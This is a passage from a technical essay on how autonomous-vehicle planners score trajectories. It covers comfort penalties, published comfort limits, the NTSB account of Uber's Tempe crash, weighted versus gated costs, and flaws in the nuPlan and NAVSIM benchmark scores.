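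Hard limits can also cause trouble in ordinary driving. Suppose a lane-keeping system limited to 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration enters a bend at 14 m/s. At a radius of 100 m it needs 2.0 m/s², but if the bend tightens to 60 m it needs 3.3 m/s², so it must slow down in time or leave the lane. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) lists a British proposal, later superseded, to let lane-keeping systems exceed the regulation's maximum in such cases. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible UN working party was divided over changes to this part of the regulation in 2020. The following year, the Dutch expert opposed a revised proposal on the maximum because it could confuse drivers about which mode the car was in.

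### From motion to cost

Designers mostly use three kinds of comfort penalty. One sums the squared acceleration or jerk over the trajectory, another takes the largest value, and a third applies only when the motion exceeds a threshold. The table compares them for the same 1 m sideways shift, done gently and abruptly. The threshold in the last row is 2 m/s², and w is a fixed penalty.

| Penalty | Formula for one sine cycle | 1 m in 3 s | 1 m in 1 s |
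|---|---|---|---|
| Squared acceleration, summed over time | 2π²y²/T³ | 0.73 | 19.7 |
| Squared jerk, summed over time | 8π⁴y²/T⁵ | 3.2 | 779 |
| Peak acceleration | 2πy/T² | 0.70 | 6.3 |
| Threshold on peak acceleration | w if 2πy/T² > 2, otherwise 0 | 0 | w |

A cost based on peak acceleration penalizes the abrupt shift 9 times as much as the gentle one. The ratio is 27 for squared acceleration and 243 for squared jerk. The choice of formula therefore affects how readily a planner makes a quick correction, even before anyone sets a weight.

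The formulas also treat repetition differently. Ten gentle shifts in a row receive ten times the penalty of one under the squared formula, the same penalty as one under the peak formula, and no penalty under the threshold. NAVSIM scores comfort with thresholds, so driving more smoothly than they require does not improve a planner's comfort score.

Squared penalties also favour low speed. A car taking a bend of radius R and angle θ at speed v has a lateral acceleration of v²/R for Rθ/v seconds, so its squared acceleration integrated over the bend is v³θ/R. Halving the speed cuts this penalty to an eighth, even though the passengers spend twice as long in the bend. The penalty is lowest when the car is stationary, so only the progress terms keep it moving.

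Reducing jerk can also increase peak acceleration. A car that brakes from 10 m/s at a constant 2 m/s² stops in 5 seconds and 25 m, but its jerk is very high at the start and end. If the braking instead builds up steadily and then eases off at the same rate, the car can stop in the same time and distance with a jerk of only 1.6 m/s³, but its peak deceleration doubles to 4 m/s². Neither measure can determine which stop is more comfortable, so that has to be tested empirically.

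Jerk is also harder to measure. A planner that stores a trajectory as a list of positions has to take differences three times to compute jerk, and each step magnifies small errors. If every position may be off by 1 cm, the error in jerk can reach 0.64 m/s³ with positions half a second apart, and 80 m/s³ with positions a tenth of a second apart. Smoothing reduces this noise but can also hide real jolts. If acceleration rises by 2 m/s² within a tenth of a second, the jerk is 20 m/s³, but averaging over a one-second window makes it appear to be only 2 m/s³.

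### Published limits

Published comfort limits differ several-fold. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) reviewed some of them in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* before running their own experiment. One source, ISO 22179, is an international standard for adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead), and its limits depend on speed. Other sources include Hoberock's 1976 survey of research on public transport and Förstberg's 2000 study of Swedish trains.

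| Source | Motion | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 22179 | Speeding up | 2 to 4 | – |
| ISO 22179 | Braking | 3.5 to 5 | 2.5 to 5 |
| Hoberock | Speeding up or braking | 1.08 to 1.47 | 2.94 |
| Förstberg, 20% report discomfort | Sideways | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Förstberg, 50% report discomfort | Sideways | 1.18 | 0.6 |
| de Winkel and colleagues, "so-so" | Forwards | 1.23 | – |
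| de Winkel and colleagues, "so-so" | Sideways | 0.98 | – |

Some of the disagreement comes from the purpose of the limits. A cruise control system has to brake hard enough to keep its distance from the car ahead, so its limits can't be set by comfort alone. De Winkel and colleagues also point out that the ISO standard gives no empirical grounds for its values.

Filtering explains some of the differences in jerk. With a second set of filters, Förstberg obtained limits of 0.52 m/s² for lateral acceleration and 1.18 m/s³ for jerk. The gentle 1 m shift described above has a peak jerk of 1.5 m/s³, so it would meet Hoberock's limit but exceed both of Förstberg's jerk limits. A jerk limit depends on the filter used to derive it, so applying it without that filter makes it stricter or looser in practice.

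Comfort also depends on the passengers' situation. Earlier research on Swedish trains found that walking passengers tolerated the least acceleration and jerk, followed by those standing and then those sitting. According to ISO 2631, a vibration standard, even seated people can find the same vibration unacceptable in one situation and exhilarating in another.

### A simulator experiment on discomfort

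De Winkel and colleagues wanted limits that apply to cars. They put 23 university staff and students, with an average age of 29, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. The participants kept their eyes closed while the platform gave them 136 short pulses forwards, backwards, left and right. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², and peak jerk went up to 15 m/s³. After each pulse, participants rated their discomfort relative to a reference pulse set at 100. At the end, they assigned numbers on the same scale to seven labels, from "excellent" to "terrible", which let the researchers compare ratings between people.

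Discomfort rose roughly linearly with peak acceleration. For forward pulses, the limits were 0.28 m/s² for "excellent", 0.89 for "good", 1.23 for "so-so" and 1.89 for "bad", and anything above 2.12 was "terrible". For sideways pulses, each limit was 0.25 m/s² lower. Extra acceleration increased discomfort even at low levels, so a penalty that stays at zero up to a threshold does not fit these ratings.

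The experiment is also relevant to the choice between peak and squared penalties. Regressions fitted separately to each participant's ratings accounted for a median of 75% of the variation when they used peak acceleration, and 57% when they used root-mean-square acceleration, which averages the squares over the pulse. The vibration model in ISO 2631 accounted for only 24%, partly because it predicts more discomfort at higher frequencies, whereas participants reported less. These results come from single pulses, and on a long drive with many bends and stops, a sum over time may well predict discomfort better than the peak.

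De Winkel and colleagues expected discomfort to rise with jerk, but on average it fell slightly. Increasing jerk from 2 to 15 m/s³ lowered the predicted discomfort rating by about 0.7 of a step on the seven-step scale, about as much as reducing forward acceleration by 0.3 m/s².

The likely reason is that, for a sine-shaped pulse with a given peak acceleration, higher jerk means a shorter pulse. For example, at a peak of 1.1 m/s², raising the jerk from 8 to 15 m/s³ shortens the pulse from 0.86 to 0.46 seconds. Some participants said that the short pulses were over too quickly to bother them, while others found the stronger kick worse. The experiment didn't include the sudden onset of hard braking, and de Winkel and colleagues do not rule out that higher jerk makes discomfort worse. Their result casts doubt on a heavy jerk penalty for brief, mild corrections, but it does not justify removing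 the penalty entirely.

The platform could move only about half a metre from its centre, so it could not reproduce long pulses with high acceleration. The sine-shaped pulses resemble small steering corrections more than bends. A right-angled bend with a radius of 50 m takes nearly 8 seconds at 10 m/s, while the longest sine pulse in the experiment lasted about 2.5 seconds. If the sideways limit for "so-so" were applied directly, a car could take this bend at no more than 7 m/s (25 km/h), and taking it at 10 m/s would count as "terrible". Most drivers would probably disagree, since the push in a bend builds up gradually and they can see it coming.

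### Nausea, surprise and individual differences

Motion sickness, unlike the brief discomfort that de Winkel and colleagues measured, comes from slow oscillation over a long period. Frequencies of about 0.1 to 0.5 cycles per second, which are typical of winding roads and stop-and-go traffic, are particularly likely to cause it. It can cause nausea and fatigue and make mental tasks harder, which matters if people expect to work in a self-driving car.

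The usual penalties do little to prevent motion sickness. Suppose a car sways sideways with a peak acceleration of 0.5 m/s², either once every five seconds or once a second. The squared acceleration is the same in both cases, but the squared jerk is 25 times lower for the slow sway. A jerk penalty therefore favours the slow sway, even though it is more nauseating. Both motions would also stay below an acceleration threshold of 1 m/s², however long the drive lasted.

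These terms don't account for surprise. After the experiment, participants told de Winkel and colleagues that the unpredictability of the pulses was uncomfortable in itself. They might have rated the same motions as more comfortable if they had been able to see the road. The acceleration may be the same whether or not a passenger can brace for it. Someone who sees a bend coming can brace, but someone who is reading can't, and neither can someone whose car brakes for something only its sensors have detected.

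Comfort also depends on the direction of movement. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, sideways motion and rotation significantly affected how comfortable and natural people found automated driving, while forward and backward motion had a less prominent effect. Sideways pulses were also the worst for comfort in the simulator. A planner that applies the same acceleration limit in every direction is therefore likely to be too lenient in bends, and one that counts only acceleration at the centre of the car leaves out rotation.

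Finally, an average can hide opposite reactions. Higher jerk reduced discomfort for 12 of the 23 participants and increased it for 6. Backward pulses were less comfortable than forward ones for 12 people but more comfortable for 6. Height, body weight, age and sex did not explain the differences in the effect of jerk, though a study of 23 mostly young adults could easily miss such a relationship. Choosing a jerk weight for a new passenger from these traits would be difficult, and a weight based on the average response would make the ride less comfortable for some passengers.

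### How a lower cost can mean worse driving

One way for a planner to reduce lateral acceleration without slowing down is to cut the corner. It starts at the outer edge of the lane, touches the inner edge halfway round and drifts back out. If the bend turns through an angle θ and the car has room w on each side of the lane centre, the largest arc that fits has a radius of

R + w(1 + c)/(1 − c), where c = cos(θ/2).

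A car 1.9 m wide, centered in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.8 m of spare room on each side. In a 30-degree bend with a radius of 50 m, it can use that room to increase the radius of its path to 96 m, which lowers its lateral acceleration at 12 m/s from 2.9 to 1.5 m/s². In a right-angled bend of the same radius, it can increase the radius of its path only to 55 m.

Many people drive like this on an empty road with a clear view, and their passengers may prefer it. But halfway round the bend, the side of the car is at the lane line. Where traffic keeps right, this puts the car next to oncoming traffic in a left-hand bend and near the kerb, where cyclists ride, in a right-hand bend. A clearance term penalises the manoeuvre only if the planner has detected someone there. Because the wider arc lowers lateral acceleration at a given speed, the planner may also go faster. With a limit of 2 m/s², it can take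 the 30-degree bend at nearly 14 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

A threshold in the comfort term can encourage late braking. Suppose a car travelling at 14 m/s approaches a stationary queue, and the comfort term is zero for braking up to 3 m/s². At 1 m/s², the car must start braking 98 m before the queue, but at 3 m/s² it can wait until it is 33 m away and arrive 4.7 seconds sooner. The comfort term is zero in both cases, so even a small reward for progress favours braking later. The passengers then watch the queue approach at full speed for nearly 5 more seconds and may well feel unsafe, even if the braking is smooth.

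A squared penalty would favour the early stop in this example, with a total of 14 against 42 for the late stop. It can still reward delay when detections are uncertain. Suppose that 99 out of 100 faint detections are false, and that a planner that responds to all of them would brake at 1 m/s² for two seconds for each false one. Over all 100 detections, its braking penalty would total 212, while a planner that waits for confirmation would total 42, all from the single real obstacle. Passengers do benefit from less needless braking, but the comfort term leaves out the risk that confirmation comes too late.

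A short planning horizon can have a similar effect. If the horizon is 4 seconds and the queue is 80 m away, a plan that holds 14 m/s ends 24 m short of the queue. This plan has no comfort cost because it involves no braking, but stopping in the remaining distance would then require braking at 4.1 m/s². A cost on the final state can prevent this by penalising plans that end at high speed close to an obstacle.

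A thresholded comfort term does not penalize motion just below its threshold, even when the motion serves no purpose. With a threshold of 2 m/s², a car could repeatedly move 1 m to the left and then 1 m to the right, with each move taking 1.8 seconds. Its peak acceleration would be 1.9 m/s², which participants in the Delft simulator would typically have called "terrible". The comfort term does not reward this weaving, but it also will not stop the planner from switching between two nearly equal paths when the predictions change slightly.

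### Braking limits and the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the car's software limited braking and jerk and delayed its response in an emergency.

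The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk beyond ±5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but the system did not alert them when the delay began.

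If the danger remained and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If braking within the limits could not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. The software was not designed to brake at its maximum just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. A car that needed slightly more braking than the limits allowed could therefore brake less hard than one in less danger.

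Uber told the investigators that it used action suppression because it was concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Needless braking can be dangerous as well as unpleasant. The case shows how limits on deceleration and jerk can affect what a car does in an emergency, but it is not direct evidence that a comfort term caused harm, because the NTSB does not attribute the delay to passenger comfort.

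The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict her path. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, recognised an emergency and began action suppression, which lasted one second. When that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, preventing the collision still required more braking than the limits allowed, so the system sounded the alert and began its plan for a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

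The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and insufficient state oversight of testing. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but concluded that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

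After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision and raised the jerk limit to ±20 m/s³. Suppose a car brakes from 20 m/s (about 45 mph) at no more than 7 m/s². With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, full braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up and the car needs 42 m to stop. With a limit of 20 m/s³, the build-up takes 0.35 seconds and the car stops in 32 m.

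Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but by then it was testing at 25 mph or less. Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. That software could also recognise that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of the new braking rules.

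## Combining the terms: weights, gates and priorities

A trajectory that leaves more room for others may be slower or less comfortable, so a planner needs a rule for trading one term against another. The simplest rule is a weighted sum. The designer assigns each term a weight, and the planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest weighted total.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose a parked van partly blocks the ego vehicle's lane, and the planner computes

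cost = wc · max(0, 1.5 − d)² + wa · a² + wp · delay,

where d is the clearance in metres, a is the peak lateral acceleration in m/s² and the delay is in seconds. The car can squeeze past the van, move out to leave more room, or wait 1.5 m behind the van until it drives off.

| | A: squeeze past | B: move out | C: wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance (m) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
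| Delay (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Cost with wc = 4, wa = 0.5, wp = 0.6 | 4.02 | **1.18** | 4.80 |
| Cost with wa raised to 5 | **4.20** | 7.66 | 4.80 |
| Cost with wc alone raised to 120 | 120.02 | 5.82 | **4.80** |

With the original weights the car moves out, as most drivers probably would. If the designer multiplies the comfort weight by ten, the car squeezes past with half a metre to spare, even though the clearance weight is the same as before. Moving out takes sideways acceleration, and the penalty for that is now larger than the penalty for passing close that it avoids. Raising the comfort weight can therefore reduce clearance. If wa rises above 20, the penalty for even the slight acceleration of squeezing past is too high, and the car waits.

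Raising only the clearance weight to 120 also makes the car wait. Moving out leaves it 20 cm short of the 1.5 m margin, and the penalty for that shortfall is now as large as the penalty for the eight-second delay.

The weights determine how the terms trade off against each other. With the original weights, coming 1 m short of the margin adds the same penalty as 6.7 seconds of delay, and a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s² adds the same penalty as 0.8 seconds. Multiplying all three weights by ten changes no decision, because only their ratios matter. The weights also have to match the units. If the software measured acceleration in multiples of gravity, a² would be about 96 times smaller, and wa would have to be 96 times larger to have the same effect.

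A planner can behave the same way over a wide range of values for a weight and then change abruptly. In this example, the car moves out for any clearance weight from just over 1 to about 94. A designer who tried 2, 10 and 50 would see no difference and might conclude that the weight hardly matters.

### Progress and haste

The delay term keeps the car from standing still indefinitely. Without it, waiting behind the van has zero cost, however long the van stays there. Too much weight on delay makes the car rush. If wp rises from 0.6 to 7, squeezing past has a cost of 4.02 and moving out has a cost of 4.38, so the car squeezes past, giving up 0.8 m of clearance to save half a second.

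Measuring progress also requires a reference for how far the car should have travelled. nuPlan, a planning benchmark with 1,300 hours of recorded driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, uses the human driver in each recording. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the progress score as the planner's distance along the route divided by the human's, with a maximum of 1, so a planner gains nothing by going farther than the human. The comparison also reduces the penalty for justified waiting, since a planner that stops for a pedestrian loses little if the human stopped too.

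The human drivers often broke the speed limit, so a planner that obeys it can't match their progress. One planner that Dauner and colleagues tested scored 100 out of 100 for keeping to the speed limit and 90 to 92 for progress. The replayed human drives scored 97 for keeping to the speed limit and 99 for progress.

nuPlan also sets a minimum. A planner that covers less than 20% of the human's distance gets zero for the whole scenario, the same as if it had hit a pedestrian. This rules out planners that score well by hardly moving, but it also gives zero to one that waits for a good reason when the human driver went ahead.

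### Limits of weighted sums

A weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose oncoming traffic prevents the car from moving out, but the car can creep past the van with 0.72 m of clearance and a 4-second delay. Leaving acceleration aside, the squared shortfall is 0.61 for creeping past, 1 for squeezing past and 0 for waiting. Creeping past beats squeezing past only if wc is more than 10.2 times wp, and it beats waiting only if wc is less than 6.6 times wp. No weights satisfy both conditions, so the planner never creeps past. The designer would have to change the clearance term, for example by raising the shortfall to the fourth power instead of squaring it.

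Creeping past is still Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. In training, *CLOVER*'s trajectory generator learns from the Pareto-optimal candidates as well as those with the highest predicted total score, which keeps compromises that a single total would discard. The planner still needs a single total to choose between candidates when it drives.

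Adding separate terms also makes each penalty independent of the others. To penalize small clearances more heavily at high speed, for example, the designer needs a term that depends on both clearance and speed.

Finally, a finite weight does not strictly rule anything out. With a delay weight of 0.6 per second, a collision penalty of 1,000 equals the penalty for 28 minutes of delay. No plan lasting a few seconds could save that much time, so a certain collision would never be worthwhile. A 1% chance of collision, however, adds only as much expected penalty as 17 seconds of delay.

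### Gates

A gate multiplies the rest of the score, so a trajectory that fails it can score zero regardless of the other terms. Suppose a gate rejects any trajectory with less than 1 m of clearance from the van, and the planner ranks the rest by acceleration and delay. With the original weights, the car still moves out. If the designer raises the comfort weight to 5, the car waits instead of squeezing past, because the gate prevents the planner from trading clearance below 1 m for a smoother ride.

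Gates create sharp boundaries. If a gate requires 1 m of clearance, a trajectory with 1.01 m passes and one with 0.99 m scores zero. *CLOVER* looks for such boundaries in NAVSIM's score during training. When a small sideways shift between two otherwise similar candidates lowers the score by more than 0.25, it adds another candidate between them so that the network trains on more examples near the drop.

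A gate can't rank trajectories that all fail it. If every option ends in a collision with another car, they all score zero, no matter how hard the impact. The planner then needs another rule, such as braking as hard as possible. Intermediate values help in some cases. For example, NAVSIM's collision gate is one half if the planner hits a traffic cone or another static object, and zero if it hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.

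### Strict priorities

Designers can also rank the terms and let a lower-ranked term matter only when the higher-ranked ones are tied. The best-known version for self-driving cars is the rulebook, which Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives each trajectory a number for how badly it violates the rule. A trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The designer may leave some pairs of rules unranked, so the rulebook may not determine which of two trajectories is better.

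Priorities can express the rule that no amount of comfort or time justifies hitting a pedestrian, which weights cannot. They also spare the designer from deciding how many seconds a life is worth. But in the parked van example, no strict ranking of the three terms makes the car move out. Waiting is best on clearance and acceleration, and squeezing past is best on delay. Moving out is second best on delay and clearance, but being second best doesn't count under a strict ranking.

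Thresholds solve this problem. If the top rule is to leave at least 1.2 m of clearance, moving out and waiting both satisfy it. The planner then chooses between them on delay and moves out. The threshold determines how much clearance the car gives up to save time, so the designer still makes that trade-off, but by choosing a threshold instead of a weight.

Strict rankings are also sensitive to noise. If clearance ranks above delay, the car will wait eight seconds to gain one centimetre, even if the clearance estimate is off by twenty centimetres. And if the top rule is to minimise the chance of a collision, the safest choice will usually be not to set off. The designer can allow a small chance of collision or treat nearly equal clearances as ties, but has to choose these tolerances as carefully as weights.

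### PDM-Closed

nuPlan combines gates with weights. In its closed-loop simulation, the planner drives for 15 seconds among vehicles that either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple driving model. The score has four gates, for collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and making too little progress. They multiply a weighted average of time-to-collision (weight 5), progress (5), compliance with the speed limit (4) and comfort (2).

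Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, developed PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner behind the Predictive Driver Model Score, and tested it on this benchmark. It starts by finding a sequence of lanes along the route and predicting that all other road users will keep their present velocity. It then generates proposals with the Intelligent Driver Model, an older formula for following traffic:

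acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²].

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the desired gap. The exponent δ determines how acceleration decreases as the car nears its target speed. On an open road the car accelerates towards v₀, and it brakes as the gap closes.

Dauner and colleagues found that no single target speed suited all scenarios, because the planner drove either too aggressively or too slowly. PDM-Closed therefore tries five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. It combines each with three lateral positions (the lane centre and 1 m to either side), which gives 15 proposals. It simulates four seconds of each proposal, including the errors the controller would make in following it, and chooses the highest-scoring one. If that proposal would still collide within two seconds, an emergency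 brake overrides it.

The scoring function that ranks the proposals closely resembles nuPlan's. It uses the same weights but omits the speed-limit term, because no proposal has a target speed above the limit. It also omits the minimum-progress gate, because the planner has no access to the distance the human drove. PDM-Closed scored 92 and 93 in the two versions of the simulation. The Intelligent Driver Model alone scored 77 and 76, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73.

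Part of this lead may come from searching directly for what the benchmark rewards. But the score fell from 92 to 86 without the forecasts, to 88 without the range of target speeds and to 89 without the sideways offsets, so the result also depended on prediction and on having good alternatives. PDM-Closed never changes lanes because, according to Dauner and colleagues, attempts often ended in a collision while the car was between lanes, which the score penalises heavily.

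### The Predictive Driver Model Score

NAVSIM uses recordings from nuPlan but gives the planner camera and lidar data instead of a perfect description of the scene. *NAVSIM* (2024) defines the score for one scene as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12.

NC is the gate for collisions and DAC is the gate for staying in the drivable area. EP is the progress term, TTC is the time-to-collision term and C is the comfort term. All five lie between 0 and 1.

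*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) gives the thresholds. NC counts only collisions that are the planner's fault, such as hitting something with the front of the car, so being hit from behind does not lower it. DAC is zero if any corner of the car leaves the lanes, intersections and parking areas. C is 1 only if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities all stay within limits taken from human driving.

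TTC is 1 if the time-to-collision stays above 0.9 seconds throughout the plan, and 0 otherwise. A plan could therefore end with the car travelling at 14 m/s, 13.3 m from a stationary queue, and still score 1. Braking at 6 m/s², the car would need over 16 m to stop.

Under PDMS, squeezing past the parked van scores higher than moving out, because the score has no clearance term. If all three options pass the gates and thresholds, and squeezing past earns full marks for progress, it scores 1. Moving out loses half a second of a four-second plan, or about an eighth of the distance, and scores 0.95. Waiting scores 0.58. The order is the same for any positive weights, because the options differ only in progress.

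A score can be robust to its weights without measuring everything that matters. *NAVSIM* reports that the top three places in a 2024 competition with 143 teams stayed the same when the organisers gave every term equal weight. But changing the weights can't show what difference a missing term would make.

PDMS also omits traffic lights and driving direction, so a planner can run a red light without penalty if it hits nothing. Dauner and colleagues tried to include traffic lights, but the labels often wrongly showed human drivers running red lights. They left out driving direction and speed limits because of technical problems or the terms' small effect.

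### Progress relative to PDM-Closed

NAVSIM measures progress against the distance that PDM-Closed could cover without colliding or leaving the road. None of PDM-Closed's proposals aims above the speed limit, so NAVSIM avoids comparing planners with human drivers who were speeding. But Dauner and colleagues had raised the planner's acceleration settings to favour progress, so the reference distance reflects somewhat hurried driving.

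A comparison in Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), *Driving on Registers*, shows the difference on NAVSIM's test scenes:

| | PDM-Closed | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions (NC) | 94.6 | 100 |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 99.8 | 100 |
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | 89.9 | 100 |
| Comfort (C) | 86.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress (EP) | 99.9 | 87.5 |
| PDMS | 89.1 | 94.8 |

The human drivers lose 5.2 points, almost entirely because they progress more slowly than PDM-Closed. A planner could therefore outscore them by driving just as safely but faster. That wouldn't be better driving if the humans were slower because they were looking out for something the score doesn't measure.

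The perfect human scores for safety partly reflect how the organisers chose the scenes. They removed scenes in which the human scored below 0.8, often because of labelling errors, and scenes in which a car that kept its speed and heading scored above 0.8. In the training set, this filtering lowered that car's average score from 79 to 22 and raised the human average from 91 to 95.

### Gates under uncertainty

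A planner can enforce a gate strictly only if it can determine whether a trajectory passes. Learned scorers have to estimate this from sensor data. Like *CLOVER*, the DrivoR planner from Kirby and colleagues predicts each component of PDMS separately. It applies the weights only when combining these predictions, so a user can make the car favour progress or comfort without retraining the network.

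If a learned scorer predicts a 10% chance of a collision, the gate is 0.9, not 0. Suppose squeezing past the van would score 1 without a collision and 0 with one, and waiting would score 0.58. A collision then loses 1 point and waiting loses 0.42, so PDMS implicitly makes hitting a pedestrian only 2.4 times as bad as standing still for four seconds. A planner that maximises the expected score will squeeze past whenever the predicted chance of a collision is below 42%.

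The supplement to *Driving on Registers* puts an exponent on each gate in the score, and raising an exponent can make its gate stricter. Standard PDMS uses an exponent of 1 for both gates. With an exponent of 10, the planner would squeeze past only if it estimated the chance of a collision at below about 5%. The exponent would make no difference for a gate that is exactly 0 or 1.

Averaging over scenes has a similar effect. No amount of progress in a scene makes up for hitting a pedestrian there, but progress in other scenes can, because a planner's final score is the mean over all 12,146 scenes in NAVSIM's test set. Raising progress by one percentage point in every scene adds 0.42 points on the 100-point scale, enough to offset fatal collisions in about 50 additional scenes.

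*S2Planner* (2026) cautions that the average score also can't be calculated from the averages of its components. Suppose a planner fails the collision gate in one scene but has a weighted average of 1, and passes the gate in another with a weighted average of 0.5. Its mean score is 0.25, but multiplying the two component averages gives 0.375.

### The extended score

The second version of NAVSIM adds terms for several of these omissions. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score as

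EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC)/16,

after applying a filter to each component that takes account of what the human driver did. The table gives the new components, with thresholds from Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*.

| Component | Role | Requirement for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Driving direction (DDC) | Gate | Less than 2 m against oncoming traffic in any one second; 2 to 6 m scores one half |
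| Traffic lights (TLC) | Gate | No corner of the car enters a zone closed by a red light |
| Lane keeping (LK) | Weight 2 | Never more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for over 2 seconds |
| History comfort (HC) | Weight 2 | Motion stays within comfort limits, including the 1.5 seconds before the plan |
| Extended comfort (EC) | Weight 2 | Successive plans differ by no more than 0.7 m/s² in acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ in jerk, 0.1 rad/s in turning rate and 0.1 rad/s² in its rate of change |

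Because the driving-direction gate uses a one-second window, it effectively measures speed. Outside intersections, a car can drive in the oncoming lane indefinitely at just under 2 m/s and receive a full score, while one that crosses briefly at 7 m/s receives zero. The gate doesn't account for whether the driver can see far enough ahead.

Extended comfort penalises a planner that keeps switching between two nearly equal paths, which ordinary comfort thresholds don't. A scorer that rates each trajectory on its own can't predict this term, which depends on the previous plan. *CLOVER* therefore includes an optional step that favours candidates close to the output of a second, steadier planner. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) explains that the evaluation drops extended comfort and rescales the remaining weights when there is no earlier plan to compare with.

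The extended score still has no clearance term, and its lane-keeping term can make the parked-van problem worse. If the car moves out to give the van more room and stays more than 0.5 m off-centre for over two seconds, its score falls to 0.84, while squeezing past near the lane centre still scores 1.

NAVSIM's second version also tests what happens after the first plan. It scores a four-second plan from the original scene, then scores more plans from artificial camera views of places the car might have reached. It averages the later scores, giving more weight to starting points close to where the first plan ended, and multiplies that average by the first score.

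Cao and colleagues compared the result with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89, against 0.83 for a single stage. They had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan doesn't support them in closed-loop evaluation, so the comparison provides no evidence about those terms.

### Waiving penalties that the human driver incurred

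The filter sets a component to 1 if the human driver scored 0 on it in the same scene. Cao and colleagues give two examples. In one, a truck hid a traffic light that the dataset wrongly labelled red, so the human driver appeared to run it. In the other, the human drove safely through a narrow turn beside a stationary car, but time-to-collision briefly fell below the threshold. Without the filter, a planner that drove the same way would lose marks in both scenes for acceptable driving.

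The filter also helps with the parked van. If the human driver moved out and failed the lane-keeping test, a planner that moves out gets full marks for lane keeping, and its score rises from 0.84 to 0.96. Squeezing past still scores 1, however, because the filter can remove a penalty for leaving more room but can't reward it.

The waiver covers the whole component, whatever the planner does. If the human came close to a parked car, the planner gets full marks for time-to-collision even if it drives straight at another vehicle and stops just short. The filter also applies only when the human scores zero, so a planner can be penalized for copying a more cautious human. If the human crosses into the oncoming lane at 7 m/s, the driving-direction score is zero and the filter waives the planner's penalty. At 4 m/s the human scores one half, so the filter doesn't apply and a planner that copies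 the human exactly loses half its score.

Changes to the filter also affect comparisons between published results. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses separate names for scores computed before and after a correction to the filter. The version of the score described in *EPDMS Metrics*, documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, keeps the formula for a single trajectory but leaves out the second stage.

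*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious problem. Before scoring, NAVSIM simulates how a car would follow both the planner's trajectory and the human's. In one software configuration, a numerical error sent nearly all the simulated cars kilometres off course. Because the human also appeared to leave the road, the filter gave planners full marks for staying on it.

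A test policy that drove straight ahead and ignored other road users scored 79.6, compared with 74.0 for the human driver and 67.1 for PDM-Closed. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the human scored 88.9, PDM-Closed 86.2 and the test policy 13.3. On a smaller set of 450 scenes, replacing only the faulty solver put the policies that ignored other road users back in last place, even with the filter on. The numerical error was therefore the direct cause of the wrong ranking, and the filter turned that error into undeserved points.

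## Why stronger optimisation can widen the gap

A planner that compares more candidate trajectories, or searches longer for better ones, usually finds one with a higher score. Whether the driving also improves depends on the errors in the score and on which trajectories the search can reach.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

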